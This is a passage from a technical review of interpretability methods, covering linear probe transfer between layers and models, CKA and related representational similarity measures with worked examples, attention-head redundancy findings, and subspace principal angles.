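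Yang and colleagues derived this formula for two contexts at one layer, not for two layers or two heads. The algebra uses only the averages and spreads of the scores, so it should also apply to components that write into the same residual stream if three conditions hold. The scores must be roughly normal. The target activations must be centred on the midpoint between their own classes, so the formula leaves out threshold shifts. The probe must point along the class difference, which a logistic-regression probe often does not.

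In the same paper, Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common activation functions in very wide networks, alignment is weaker after the activation function than before it. They also find signs of this in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Two sets of neurons may therefore look less aligned when researchers record their outputs than when they record the inputs to their activation functions.

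Tsatsos's main experiment tests how well an angle alone predicts transfer. In the four model families, distillation rotated the class-difference direction between harmful and harmless prompts by 30.5° to 35.1°. The base model's probe, applied unchanged at the same layer after distillation, had an AUC between 0.011 below and 0.010 above its original value.

Part of that stability comes from the choice of comparison, since the distilled models were slightly easier to probe than the base models. Compared with each successor's own probe, the transferred probes still lost only 0.006 to 0.033. If the classes were round clouds of equal size, a rotation of θ would preserve a fraction cos θ of the separation, or 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

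Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated about as much as the safety direction. Across all eight successors, including four chat models, the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The evidence is limited to 450 training prompts and four model families, and Tsatsos treats the comparison with cos θ as exploratory.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can break transfer completely. Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into the weights of Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes trained on the default assistant reached a correlation of 0.94 on the assistant's activations but −0.10 on the sadist's. Probes trained on the sadist reached 0.71 on the sadist's activations but +0.05 on the assistant's. Transfer should also be easier between a base model and its successor than between two components of one network, because the successor's layer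 started as an exact copy of the base model's. If the angle is a poor guide to transfer even between such closely related layers, researchers comparing heads or layers within a network should measure transfer directly.

### Preference probes across the layers of Gemma-3-27B

The most detailed example of a matrix between layers also comes from Gilg and colleagues. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and used those choices to fit a utility score for each task. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message, with one probe at each of twenty layers from 3% to 95% of the network's depth. The correlation between predicted and held-out utilities was about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32, and declined slowly up to layer 59.

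The probes' weight vectors fall into an early block, layers 2 to 17, and a late block, layers 29 to 59. Any two probes in the late block have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and those from neighbouring layers there have at least 0.8. Early probes are close to orthogonal to late ones. Within the late block, a probe trained on one layer does nearly as well on another layer as that layer's own probe, but probes transfer poorly between the blocks in either direction.

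Gilg and colleagues interpret this as "a single axis held stable across most of the network". Residual carry-forward is a simpler explanation for the agreement in the later layers, which covers a little over half of the network's depth. The probes take full residual states as input, so a signal written once in the middle layers would still be present at layer 59 if nothing removed it.

Carry-forward fits the numbers well. Suppose a probe's correlation with utility is 0.82 at layer 32, and later layers add only unrelated variation along the probe's weights. If that raises the variance of the scores by a quarter, the correlation falls to 0.82/√1.25, or 0.73. We would therefore expect a slow decline even if no late layer added any information about preference.

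The cosines, some as low as 0.5, are compatible with either account. A signal that merely persists should keep its direction, but the noise changes from layer to layer, which changes the probe's weights. Even at a single layer, retraining with fewer task sources lowered the cosine to 0.705.

A better clue comes from replacing the activation at the closing token with one from a prompt that lists the two tasks in the opposite order. This changed the model's choice in more than half of cases at layers 28 to 34, but almost never from layer 35 on, even though preference remained readable from the token well past that point. In much of the late block, therefore, the information is still present at that token but the model's choice no longer depends on it there. This fits a leftover signal, although it doesn't rule out that some late layers write the signal again.

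Carry-forward can't explain why there are two blocks. What the early layers wrote should persist as well, so early probes should keep some of their accuracy in later layers. Since they transfer poorly, later layers must have cancelled or swamped the early signal, and some layers between the blocks must have written preference along a new axis. The matrix is good evidence for this change in the middle of the network, but weak evidence that the late layers each encode preference.

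Applying the layer 32 probe to each later layer's update, instead of the full state, would distinguish the two explanations. The probe's correlation should be near zero if the late signal is carried forward, and should approach that of a probe trained on those updates if late layers rewrite the signal along the same axis.

Training probes on layer updates is practical. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences made from entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". In the Qwen3 model they studied most closely, probes transferred best between vocabularies in the middle layers, where the visible word was harder to recover. Because the updates exclude the state inherited from earlier layers, the middle layers must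 have written information about the pattern. Zhang and colleagues changed the words but kept the layer fixed, so their result doesn't show whether different layers write the pattern along the same direction.

### Fitting a map first

Aligned transfer is meant for duplicates that write in different directions. The simplest version fits a matrix M by least squares on the training inputs,

M = argmin Σₓ ‖M·wⱼ(x) − wᵢ(x)‖²

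and then applies probe i to M·wⱼ(x) on held-out inputs. For toy copies in orthogonal directions, the fitted map turns u₂ into u₁, and transfer rises from 50% to 100%.

For the heuristics, however, on every input at least one of the two components writes zero, so component 2's write does not predict component 1's. The best map is therefore M = 0, and transfer through it is at chance, even when the heuristics share a direction and direct transfer matched the ceiling.

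That separation depends on pairing the writes input by input. A researcher could instead fit the map to class averages, matching component 2's average write for each label to component 1's. For y = +1, component 2's average is a quarter of 4u₂, or u₂, and component 1's is u₁. The map again turns u₂ into u₁, but now a probe transfers between the heuristics at its full 62.5% accuracy.

| Network | Own probe | Direct transfer | Map fitted to paired inputs | Map fitted to class averages |
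|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, common direction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies, orthogonal directions | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Heuristics, common direction | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Heuristics, orthogonal directions | 62.5% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

Only the map fitted to paired inputs separates copies from heuristics in all four networks, and the separation is this clean only because the toy heuristics never overlap. If one component writes the label on every input and another writes it only on group 1, a map fitted from either one to the other gives a transfer equal to its ceiling, the target's own-probe accuracy. That is 100% when the target is the first component and 62.5% when it is the second. The ceilings should therefore be compared too, because both transfers match them even though the first component covers four times as many inputs.

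Least squares can also create agreement for a more general reason. The product pᵢ·M·wⱼ(x) is exactly the prediction from a linear regression of probe i's score on component j's write, so fitting the map and then applying probe i is the same as training a new probe on component j with probe i's scores as the labels. If probe i is accurate, its scores are almost the true labels, and aligned transfer will come close to component j's own-probe accuracy whatever direction component j uses. Successful transfer therefore shows that component j's write predicts probe i's score, but it isn't evidence that the two components share a format.

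*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of random features. In the paper's simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 features. A map fitted to a wide component can succeed for the same reason, so the whole procedure is worth repeating on an untrained copy of the network.

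Another problem is that full linear maps are large. A map with an offset has d² + d parameters for activations of width d, which is about 28.9 million for one pair of layers in Gemma-3-27B, whose residual stream has a width of 5,376. With fewer inputs than dimensions, such a map can normally fit the training pairs exactly, even if they have been shuffled at random. Testing on held-out inputs exposes this overfitting, and a map fitted to shuffled pairs gives a useful baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that a set of full maps for all the layers and their attention and MLP outputs can approach half the model's parameter count. The paper proposes a more compact design that works for all these kinds of output.

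Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter method. It allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. To find the best one, form the matrix Σₓ wᵢ(x)·wⱼ(x)ᵀ, factor it by singular value decomposition as U·S·Vᵀ, and take

R = U·Vᵀ

A rotation can't amplify a faint signal, so agreement under Procrustes is stronger evidence than agreement under least squares, provided that the researcher fitted the rotation to paired inputs. If the fit uses only the class difference, it will always produce a match, because some rotation carries any direction onto any other. Procrustes can also miss a real match. For example, if the label accounts for half of component i's variation but only 1% of component j's, the best rotation will mostly align the larger, unrelated parts of the two writes.

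A researcher can penalise the map for departing from the identity instead of restricting it to rotations. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) writes the map as x′ = x + W·x + b, so that a penalty on large weights pulls it towards leaving the activation unchanged. This is a sensible default for layers that share the residual stream's coordinates. The size of W roughly indicates how much realignment the data required.

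Those maps came from the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The tuned lens has a separate map, or translator, for each layer. It turns that layer's residual state into one that the model's final output matrix can read:

logits = W_U·(W_L·h_L + b_L)

Training adjusts W_L and b_L to bring the resulting next-token probabilities as close as possible to the model's actual ones. Translating two layers this way puts them in roughly the same coordinates, so a probe trained on one can be applied to the other. The fit uses no labels for the probed property, so it can't create agreement between the layers by learning from those labels.

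Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's translator to other layers. They defined the transfer penalty as the resulting rise in prediction loss, and it was low in the largest Pythia model they tested, especially between nearby layers. Since the translators take full residual states as input, this result has the same ambiguity as the preference matrix. The translators may also lose the property being studied. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the tuned lens is built to show what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. Two layers could both hold a fact that doesn't affect the next token, and the translators aren't trained to preserve it.

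Lee and Kondor give a theoretical basis for aligned transfer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Under their assumptions, if two models linearly encode the same family of concepts, each has a map into a common space, and a probe can be transferred from one model to the other through that space. The same reasoning suggests that components with the same content should pass an aligned test. The theorem doesn't imply that components that pass have the same content, because it assumes shared concepts, and the researcher is testing whether the components share any.

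The choice of probe also affects how easy a transfer test is to pass. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares two procedures on 42 pairs of models. One fixes the receiving model's best probe before alignment. The other uses the aligned activations to pick whichever layer's probe does best on validation data. The second is easier to pass because only one of the probes has to fit. For a claim about two particular components, the probe should be fixed in advance.

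### Attention heads

No published study appears to have trained a probe on one attention head's output and tested it on other heads in the same model. The closest studies keep the component fixed and change the inputs.

In an early example, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified heads that move an item to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". These heads appear in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers trained a probe on number tokens to read the last digit. When they applied it unchanged to days, months, letters and number words, it correctly gave the item's position in its sequence, modulo 10 (2 for "February", for example), in 94 of 102 cases.

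The probe transferred impressively across kinds of token, but it read the output of the first MLP block, which is the successor head's input. The result shows that numbers and months reach the head in a common code. It does not show what two successor heads write, or whether they write it in the same way. Being able to read the code also did not guarantee control over the head. When Gould and colleagues edited the input using the features they had found for each last digit, the edits failed for days and letters.

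*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on attention-head outputs to detect whether text was truthful. These probes consistently outperformed probes trained on full layer activations. The paper tested the probes on new tasks but not on other heads.

The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small would be a natural first test because they all copy a name to the output. A probe for the correct name should transfer directly among them if they write into the directions that the output matrix reads. Heads whose outputs are not read by the same component are less likely to share directions. Each head in that model can write into at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. If two heads wrote into random 64-dimensional subspaces, a vector from one would on average have only a twelfth of its squared length in the other's subspace. Direct transfer between such heads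 would probably be close to chance even if they encoded identical information.

A head can also perform more than one task, so each task needs its own matrix instead of one matrix per model. For example, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helps complete acronyms, and two heads could share a representation for sequences but not for acronyms.

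## Comparing activation geometry with CKA and related measures

A probe compares two components on one labelled property, whereas similarity measures need no labels and score how similar the components' full outputs are on the same inputs. The most widely used measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two components arrange the inputs relative to one another. CKA doesn't depend on which directions each component writes in, so it can match copies that direct probe transfer misses. But a high score may reflect shared information unrelated to the property under study.

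CKA is appealing partly because Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that it could match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, while several older measures could not. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recount this result in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

### What CKA computes

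Put component i's writes in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Put component j's writes in Y, with the inputs in the same order, and subtract the mean from every column. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of X and one coordinate of Y. The numerator adds up the squares of all these covariances, and the denominator scales the result so that X compared with itself scores 1. That gives a quick check on the formula, because it is easy to square the two norms in the denominator by mistake. X compared with itself would then score 1/‖XᵀX‖_F², a number that changes with the units of the activations.

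Subtracting the means is essential. Suppose one component writes 10 + f and another writes 10 + g, where f and g are independent with variance 1. Without centring, the formula gives 100²/101², or 0.98, because both components write roughly the same constant every time. With centring it gives 0.

If each component writes along a single line, CKA is the squared correlation between their contents, aᵢ(x) and aⱼ(x). For writes with many dimensions, it helps to look at pairs of inputs. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K(s,t) is the dot product of component i's writes on inputs s and t, so it is large when the component responds to the two inputs in a similar way. Rearranging the numerator gives

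‖XᵀY‖_F² = Σₛ Σₜ K(s,t) · L(s,t)

and CKA becomes the cosine between the two similarity matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, give the same interpretation. The score is high when the pairs of inputs that look alike to one component also look alike to the other.

Rotating a component's writes doesn't change CKA, because every dot product between them, and therefore K, stays the same. Multiplying all the writes by a constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Stretching one direction more than another does change the score. If X = (f, g) and Y = (f, 3g), each component determines the other exactly, but CKA is 10/√(2 · 82), or 0.78. This sensitivity to stretching is another reason to record attention heads after the output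 matrix W_O, since the coordinates before it are arbitrary.

On the toy network, CKA is 1 for any two copies and 0 for any two heuristics, whether the two components write along a common direction or orthogonal ones. Two copies both write y on every input, so their similarity matrices are identical. Two heuristics never write on the same input, and each one's writes average zero, so all the covariances between them are zero. Direct probe transfer did not separate these cases.

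Values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. In the toy setting, each of these pairs has a CKA of 0.25:

- One component writes the label on every input, and the other writes it only on group 1.
- One component covers groups 1 and 2, and the other covers groups 2 and 3.
- Both components write the label on every input, but each adds its own independent noise with the same variance as the label.

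The last pair are noisy copies, and the middle pair are overlapping heuristics. CKA also ignores sign, so a component that writes y and one that writes −y score 1. This score correctly reflects their shared content, but the two components push the network's answer in opposite directions.

### How the alternatives differ

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction a in X and a direction b in Y that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers usually report the average correlation. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the result, so (f, g) and (f, 3g) match perfectly. CCA weights a direction that accounts for 1% of a component's variation as heavily as one that accounts for 90%.

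Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the weakest directions before applying CCA. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) write that SVCCA usually keeps enough directions to retain about 95% of the variance. They point out that CKA also reduces the influence of weak directions, but by giving them less weight instead of removing them.

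Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best rotation of one set of writes onto the other:

d² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Unlike CKA, it depends on overall scale unless both matrices are first divided by their norms. The matching similarity score, which like CKA runs from 0 to 1, is ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F · ‖Y‖_F). CKA adds up squared singular values in its numerator, so it gives the strongest shared directions more weight than Procrustes does.

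Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a table of dissimilarities between inputs for each component and compares the tables. The choice of dissimilarity measure determines which differences between components RSA ignores. Rotating a component's activations doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. Cosine distance is also unaffected by rotation, and it ignores the magnitude of the component's output for each input, so weak and strong outputs count equally. Correlation distance can change under rotation because it subtracts each activation vector's average across coordinates, which depends on the choice of axes.

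| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarity matrices over inputs | Rotation, overall scale |
| CCA | Best-correlated pairs of directions | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | The same, among the strongest directions | Linear maps among those directions, and everything outside them |
| Procrustes distance | Writes after the best rotation | Rotation |
| RSA | Tables of dissimilarity between inputs | Rotation or response strength, depending on the dissimilarity |

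None of these measures compares where in the residual stream two components write. That requires a test of directions, such as principal angles.

### Shared nuisances and hidden features

A component's output usually carries information beyond the property under study. A head that responds to plurality may also respond to sentence length or position in the text. When these other variables account for most of the variation in the output, they also determine most of the CKA score.

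Suppose one component writes X = (3p, f₁) and the other writes Y = (3p, f₂), where p is a nuisance such as sentence length, f₁ and f₂ are different features, and all three variables are independent with variance 1. The only nonzero covariance between the components is 9, from p. The numerator of CKA is therefore 81 and each norm in the denominator is √(81 + 1). This gives a CKA of 81/82, or about 0.99, which makes the components look like copies even though f₁ and f₂ are unrelated.

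The opposite error occurs when X = (f, 3p) and Y = (f, 3q). Both components carry f exactly, but each also has a strong nuisance variable of its own. The only nonzero covariance between the components is 1, from f, so CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. Someone who relied on this score would conclude that the components have almost nothing in common.

Other measures change the scores but don't solve the problem:

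| Component 1 | Component 2 | CKA | Average CCA correlation | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (f, g) | (f, 3g) | 0.78 | 1 | 0.89 |
| (3p, f₁) | (3p, f₂) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| (f, 3p) | (f, 3q) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

CCA gives the second and third pairs the same score because the components in each pair share one of their two variables, and CCA doesn't distinguish a shared feature from a shared nuisance. SVCCA gives the same result here, since p accounts for only 90% of the variance and the 95% rule keeps both directions. If the nuisances had a coefficient of 5 instead of 3, they would account for 96% of the variance. SVCCA would then discard the features and return 1 for the second pair and 0 for the third.

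### Removing nuisances before the comparison

If researchers can measure a nuisance, they can regress it out. For a centred nuisance p, the part of X that p doesn't predict is

X′ = X − p · (pᵀX) / (pᵀp)

The same step applies to Y. In the shared-nuisance example, this leaves f₁ in one component and f₂ in the other, and CKA falls from 0.99 to 0. In the hidden-feature example, removing p and q leaves f in both, and CKA rises from 0.01 to 1.

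Regressing out the nuisance p fails if p is correlated with the feature f. Suppose both components write f on one coordinate and independent noise of variance 0.5 on a second, which gives a CKA of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If p has a correlation of 0.8 with f, regressing it out removes 64% of the feature's variance and lowers CKA to 0.34, although the components encode f as accurately as before.

Regression can also create a match. Suppose one component writes f₁, another writes f₂, and the researchers regress out s = f₁ + f₂ as a nuisance. This could happen if s were the network's confidence in its answer and both features contributed to it. The first component is left with (f₁ − f₂)/2 and the second with (f₂ − f₁)/2. These differ only in sign, so CKA rises from 0 to 1. Properties of the input, such as length or position, are therefore safer to remove than quantities that the network computes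 from the components' writes.

Another approach is to keep only the activity related to the feature. The simplest version averages each component's writes over all inputs with the same label and compares the averages. This is useless with a yes-or-no label because each component has only two averages. After centring, they are equal and opposite, so any two components that carry the label at all score 1. The toy heuristics would look like copies, as they did when a map fitted to class averages aligned them.

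A better version applies each component's own probe and compares the probes' scores input by input. This recovers the hidden feature f and still gives 0 for the toy heuristics. The comparison becomes less informative as the probes become more accurate, because two accurate probes must largely agree. For example, if two components' yes-or-no readouts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the readouts have a correlation of 0.64 and a CKA of 0.41. Two components that reach the label from different cues could easily produce those numbers. The probes' errors are more informative, since copies should make the same mistakes.

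### Too few inputs

CKA overestimates similarity when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. The diagonal entries of K and L compare each input with itself, so they are always positive, even if the components are unrelated. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, random writes are nearly orthogonal to one another, so the off-diagonal entries are comparatively small. Both matrices then resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, and the cosine between them approaches 1.

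Murphy and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated matrices of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. An approximation they quote from earlier work gives roughly 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. If both matrices have P columns and N rows, the approximation simplifies to

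CKA of unrelated data ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

If two unrelated components evenly filled the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma-3-27B's residual stream, their CKA would be about 0.84 on 1,000 inputs and 0.05 on 100,000. For heads in GPT-2 small, with 64 dimensions each, the same calculation gives 0.06 on 1,000 inputs. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than random numbers, which usually makes this upward bias smaller. But the bias differs between a head and an MLP block, so their standard CKA scores are not comparable.

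The correction starts by setting the diagonals of K and L to zero. Calling the results K̃ and L̃, and writing 1 for a vector of ones, the corrected numerator for N inputs is

S(K, L) = [ Σₛₜ K̃(s,t)·L̃(s,t) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((N−1)(N−2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (N−2) ] / (N(N−3))

The last two terms in the square brackets replace explicit centring. Debiased CKA is S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) · S(L, L)). Unlike standard CKA, it can be negative, and it stayed near zero for the random matrices at every width.

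The difference also matters with real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They used functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854. They then shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Standard CKA barely fell for the MRI data and did not change for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling and small but positive for the correctly paired MRI data. Only the debiased version recovered the established finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers.

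The shuffled control is easy to apply to network components. Permuting the rows of one component's matrix keeps the geometry of its writes but breaks their pairing with the other component's rows. Any similarity that remains can't come from the two components responding alike to particular inputs. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a baseline for the score.

Debiasing doesn't make the estimate exact. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. Debiased CKA divides by the square root of two estimated quantities, and this introduces error even when all three estimates are unbiased. The paper studies an unnormalised relative of CKA, the centered kernel distance (CKD):

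CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries in the two centred similarity matrices, each divided by its number of neurons. Since CKD² is a sum with no ratio in it, an unbiased estimator is possible. Xiong and colleagues obtain one by leaving out every term that pairs an input or a neuron with itself. They also bound its variance:

Var ≤ C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

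M is the number of inputs, N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems, and C is a constant that depends on how extreme the neurons' responses are. The rate doesn't get worse with more complex inputs, so natural images are not inherently harder than simple patterns. Simulations with random networks, trained image networks and recordings from macaque visual cortex were consistent with the bound.

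The bound implies that adding inputs stops helping once the number of neurons is the limiting factor. With 64 neurons from each system, ε is 0.0323 for 1,000 inputs and 0.0313 for 100,000. Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many inputs as neurons. Their advice is for researchers who record a sample of neurons and want to generalise to a larger population, as in neuroscience. Researchers comparing two particular heads can record every coordinate, so the only sampling error comes from the inputs, and adding more continues to help.

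CKD depends on scale, which is a drawback when testing for duplication. If one component writes y and another writes 3y, each on a single coordinate, CKA is 1 but CKD² is (9 − 1)², or 64. Dividing each component's writes by their overall spread removes this difference, but it reintroduces a ratio, which brings back the bias. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is a better measure, and they recommend using several measures together. They suggest a permutation test for whether CKD is zero, because bootstrap estimates of its error are unreliable at zero.

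### Dominant inputs and deliberate shifts

Even with plenty of data, a few inputs with very large activations can determine the CKA score. This is because each entry of K is a product of two writes, and CKA multiplies entries of K by entries of L.

Suppose two components' writes are unrelated on 999 inputs, with variance 1 along a single line, and both components write a value of 100 on one more input. The sum of products is about 10,000, almost all of it from that last input, and each component's sum of squares is about 11,000. This gives a correlation of 0.91 and a CKA of 0.83. Without that input, CKA would be close to zero.

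Debiasing removes the effect of a single input with very large writes, because that effect appears on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, but it doesn't help when there are two or more such inputs. If two of 1,000 inputs have a value of 100 in both components, their product lies off the diagonal, and debiased CKA is still about 0.83. A simple safeguard is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest writes. Scaling every write to the same length also works, but it suits heuristics badly, because a component that writes almost nothing on most inputs would have its noise there amplified to the size of its real responses.

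According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed in several papers from 2022 and 2023 that CKA is also sensitive to shifting a subset of the inputs. Davari and colleagues could change the score to almost any value without changing what the network did.

For example, if component 1 writes f and component 2 is an exact copy, their CKA is 1. Shifting component 2's writes on a random half of the inputs by 6 units, along a direction that no later component reads, makes its centred output (f, ±3) and lowers CKA to 1/√82, or 0.11. The network's output does not change if normalisation factors stay fixed. Applying the same shift to two components with unrelated features would produce a CKA of 0.99. Whether an input is in the shifted half then plays the role that sentence length played in the earlier example.

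Similarity scores can also fail to match function in networks that nobody has manipulated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, such as remembering the last nonzero value on each of three input lines. The networks varied in architecture, activation function and size, and all learned the tasks well. SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function, and CKA grouped them similarly. In some cases, trained and untrained networks of one architecture scored as more alike than trained networks of different architectures. The networks were much more alike in their fixed points (the states at which their activity settles) and in the transitions between those states.

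That study compared separate networks, but its result suggests a control for comparing components. Two heads in the same layer share an architecture and read the same input, so their writes might be somewhat similar even before training. Computing CKA for the same two heads in an untrained copy of the network would measure that similarity.

### Two findings about attention heads

Two recent papers on making language models faster report seemingly opposite findings on how similar attention heads are. One describes heads with nearly orthogonal outputs, and the other describes heads so similar in what they attend to that one can stand in for 32.

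Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, computed cosine similarities between the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers of 16 heads). Similarities within a layer covered a wide range, and in most layers at least one pair of heads was close to orthogonal. They also translated each head's output into next-token predictions and found that heads in the middle and late layers favoured many different tokens. They concluded that the heads in a layer are "not redundant copies".

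The cosines don't support that conclusion. A layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, so one pair can be nearly orthogonal while many others match closely. More importantly, two heads can encode the same fact along orthogonal directions, so a low cosine doesn't show that they encode different things. The predicted tokens have the same limitation, because the output matrix can map those directions to different tokens.

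The comparison also depends on where the head outputs were recorded. The paper's notation defines a head's output as the vector before W_O. If the cosines use that vector, they compare coordinates that are specific to each head. In Qwen3-1.7B, groups of heads also share one value matrix, so two heads in a group that attend to the same tokens have the same vector before W_O but can still write along different directions after it.

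Tan and colleagues also tested the heads causally, in a task that requires finding a fact in a long text. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing a different answer. Only 29 of the 448 heads had a noticeable effect, while 407 had almost none. The heads therefore differ greatly in importance for the task, but the 407 may still have the information. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that single-head tests underestimate the importance of heads with backups.

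In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for interchangeable heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts of about 8,000 tokens, identified the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most, and measured how much of another head's attention went to the same tokens. The overlap was very high except in the first layer. It remained substantial after they excluded the opening tokens, which most heads attend to heavily whatever the text. The heads differed mainly in how widely they spread their attention.

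This similarity was strong enough to save computation. The method averages the queries and keys of a group of heads into one proxy head and uses the proxy's attention to decide which blocks of text the real heads process. With one proxy for all 32 heads in a layer, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.2 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 89.5 for full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies. With one proxy for all 64 heads in a layer, Llama-3.1-70B's score dropped from 65.0 to 62.2.

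The proxy replaces only the choice of blocks. Each head still receives its own budget of blocks, computes its own attention weights within them and applies its own output matrix. The benchmark results therefore show that the heads need roughly the same parts of the text, but not that any one head could replace the others.

Even the attention weights may differ despite high overlap. Suppose one head gives 90% of its attention to token A and 5% to token B, and another head does the reverse. Both tokens are among the top 1,024 for each head, so the overlap is at least 95% in both directions. The first head's output still depends mostly on A, and the second's mostly on B.

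Identical attention weights wouldn't answer the question either, because heads also differ in what they extract from the tokens they attend to. Two heads could attend to the same noun, with one writing whether it is plural and the other whether it names a person. Heads can also attend to different tokens and write the same information, for example when one reads plurality from "these" and the other from the noun.

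The two findings are therefore compatible. Heads that read the same tokens can write in orthogonal directions, and it is still unknown in both models whether those heads duplicate content. A more direct test would record the heads' writes after W_O on the same inputs and compute debiased CKA between them, with a shuffled baseline and with position and other known nuisance variables regressed out. Pairs with high attention overlap and nearly orthogonal writes would be the most informative to test. For these pairs, a high score would suggest that the heads write the same content in different directions, and a low score would suggest that they take different information from the same text.

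## Measuring whether components share a subspace

Subspace measures compare only the directions in which components write, so unlike CKA, they don't depend on the inputs. A subspace contains every vector you can make by scaling and adding a set of basis directions. For example, two basis directions give a plane. Two components that write into the same subspace can influence the same later components, whether or not they respond to the same inputs.

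### Three ways to obtain a subspace

The first way to find a head's subspace uses its weights. The columns of the head's output matrix W_O span all the directions it can write to, which in GPT-2 small form a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Computing this subspace requires no data, and it is the same for every prompt.

The second way uses the main directions of the head's recorded writes. Researchers put the centred writes in a matrix with one row per input, compute its singular value decomposition and keep enough of the leading right singular vectors to cover, for example, 95% of the variance. These vectors span the subspace where the head mostly writes on those inputs.

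The third way uses the span of the weight vectors from a set of probes for one property, such as ten probes for a digit from 0 to 9. Probe weights tilt to cancel noise, so their span describes how best to read the digit, which may differ from where the head writes it. The span of the ten class averages, after subtracting their overall mean, is a safer choice and has at most nine dimensions.

The three kinds of subspace can give different results for the same pair of heads. Suppose two heads both write sentence length along a direction e₁ with a standard deviation of 3. The first also writes plurality along e₂ and the second along e₃, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the three directions are orthogonal. The leading direction of the writes is e₁ for both heads, so the subspaces spanned by the leading directions coincide, while the plurality subspaces are orthogonal. The weight subspaces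 share at least e₁ but could share all 64 dimensions, most of which neither head uses on these inputs. Only the plurality subspaces show whether the heads write plurality along the same direction.

### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Let the columns of U and U′ be orthonormal bases (unit vectors at right angles to one another) for two m-dimensional subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to that first pair, and so on up to m. The singular values of UᵀU′ give the cosines of all the angles at once:

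cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀU′)

The projection kernel is the sum of their squares:

PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ = ‖UᵀU′‖_F²

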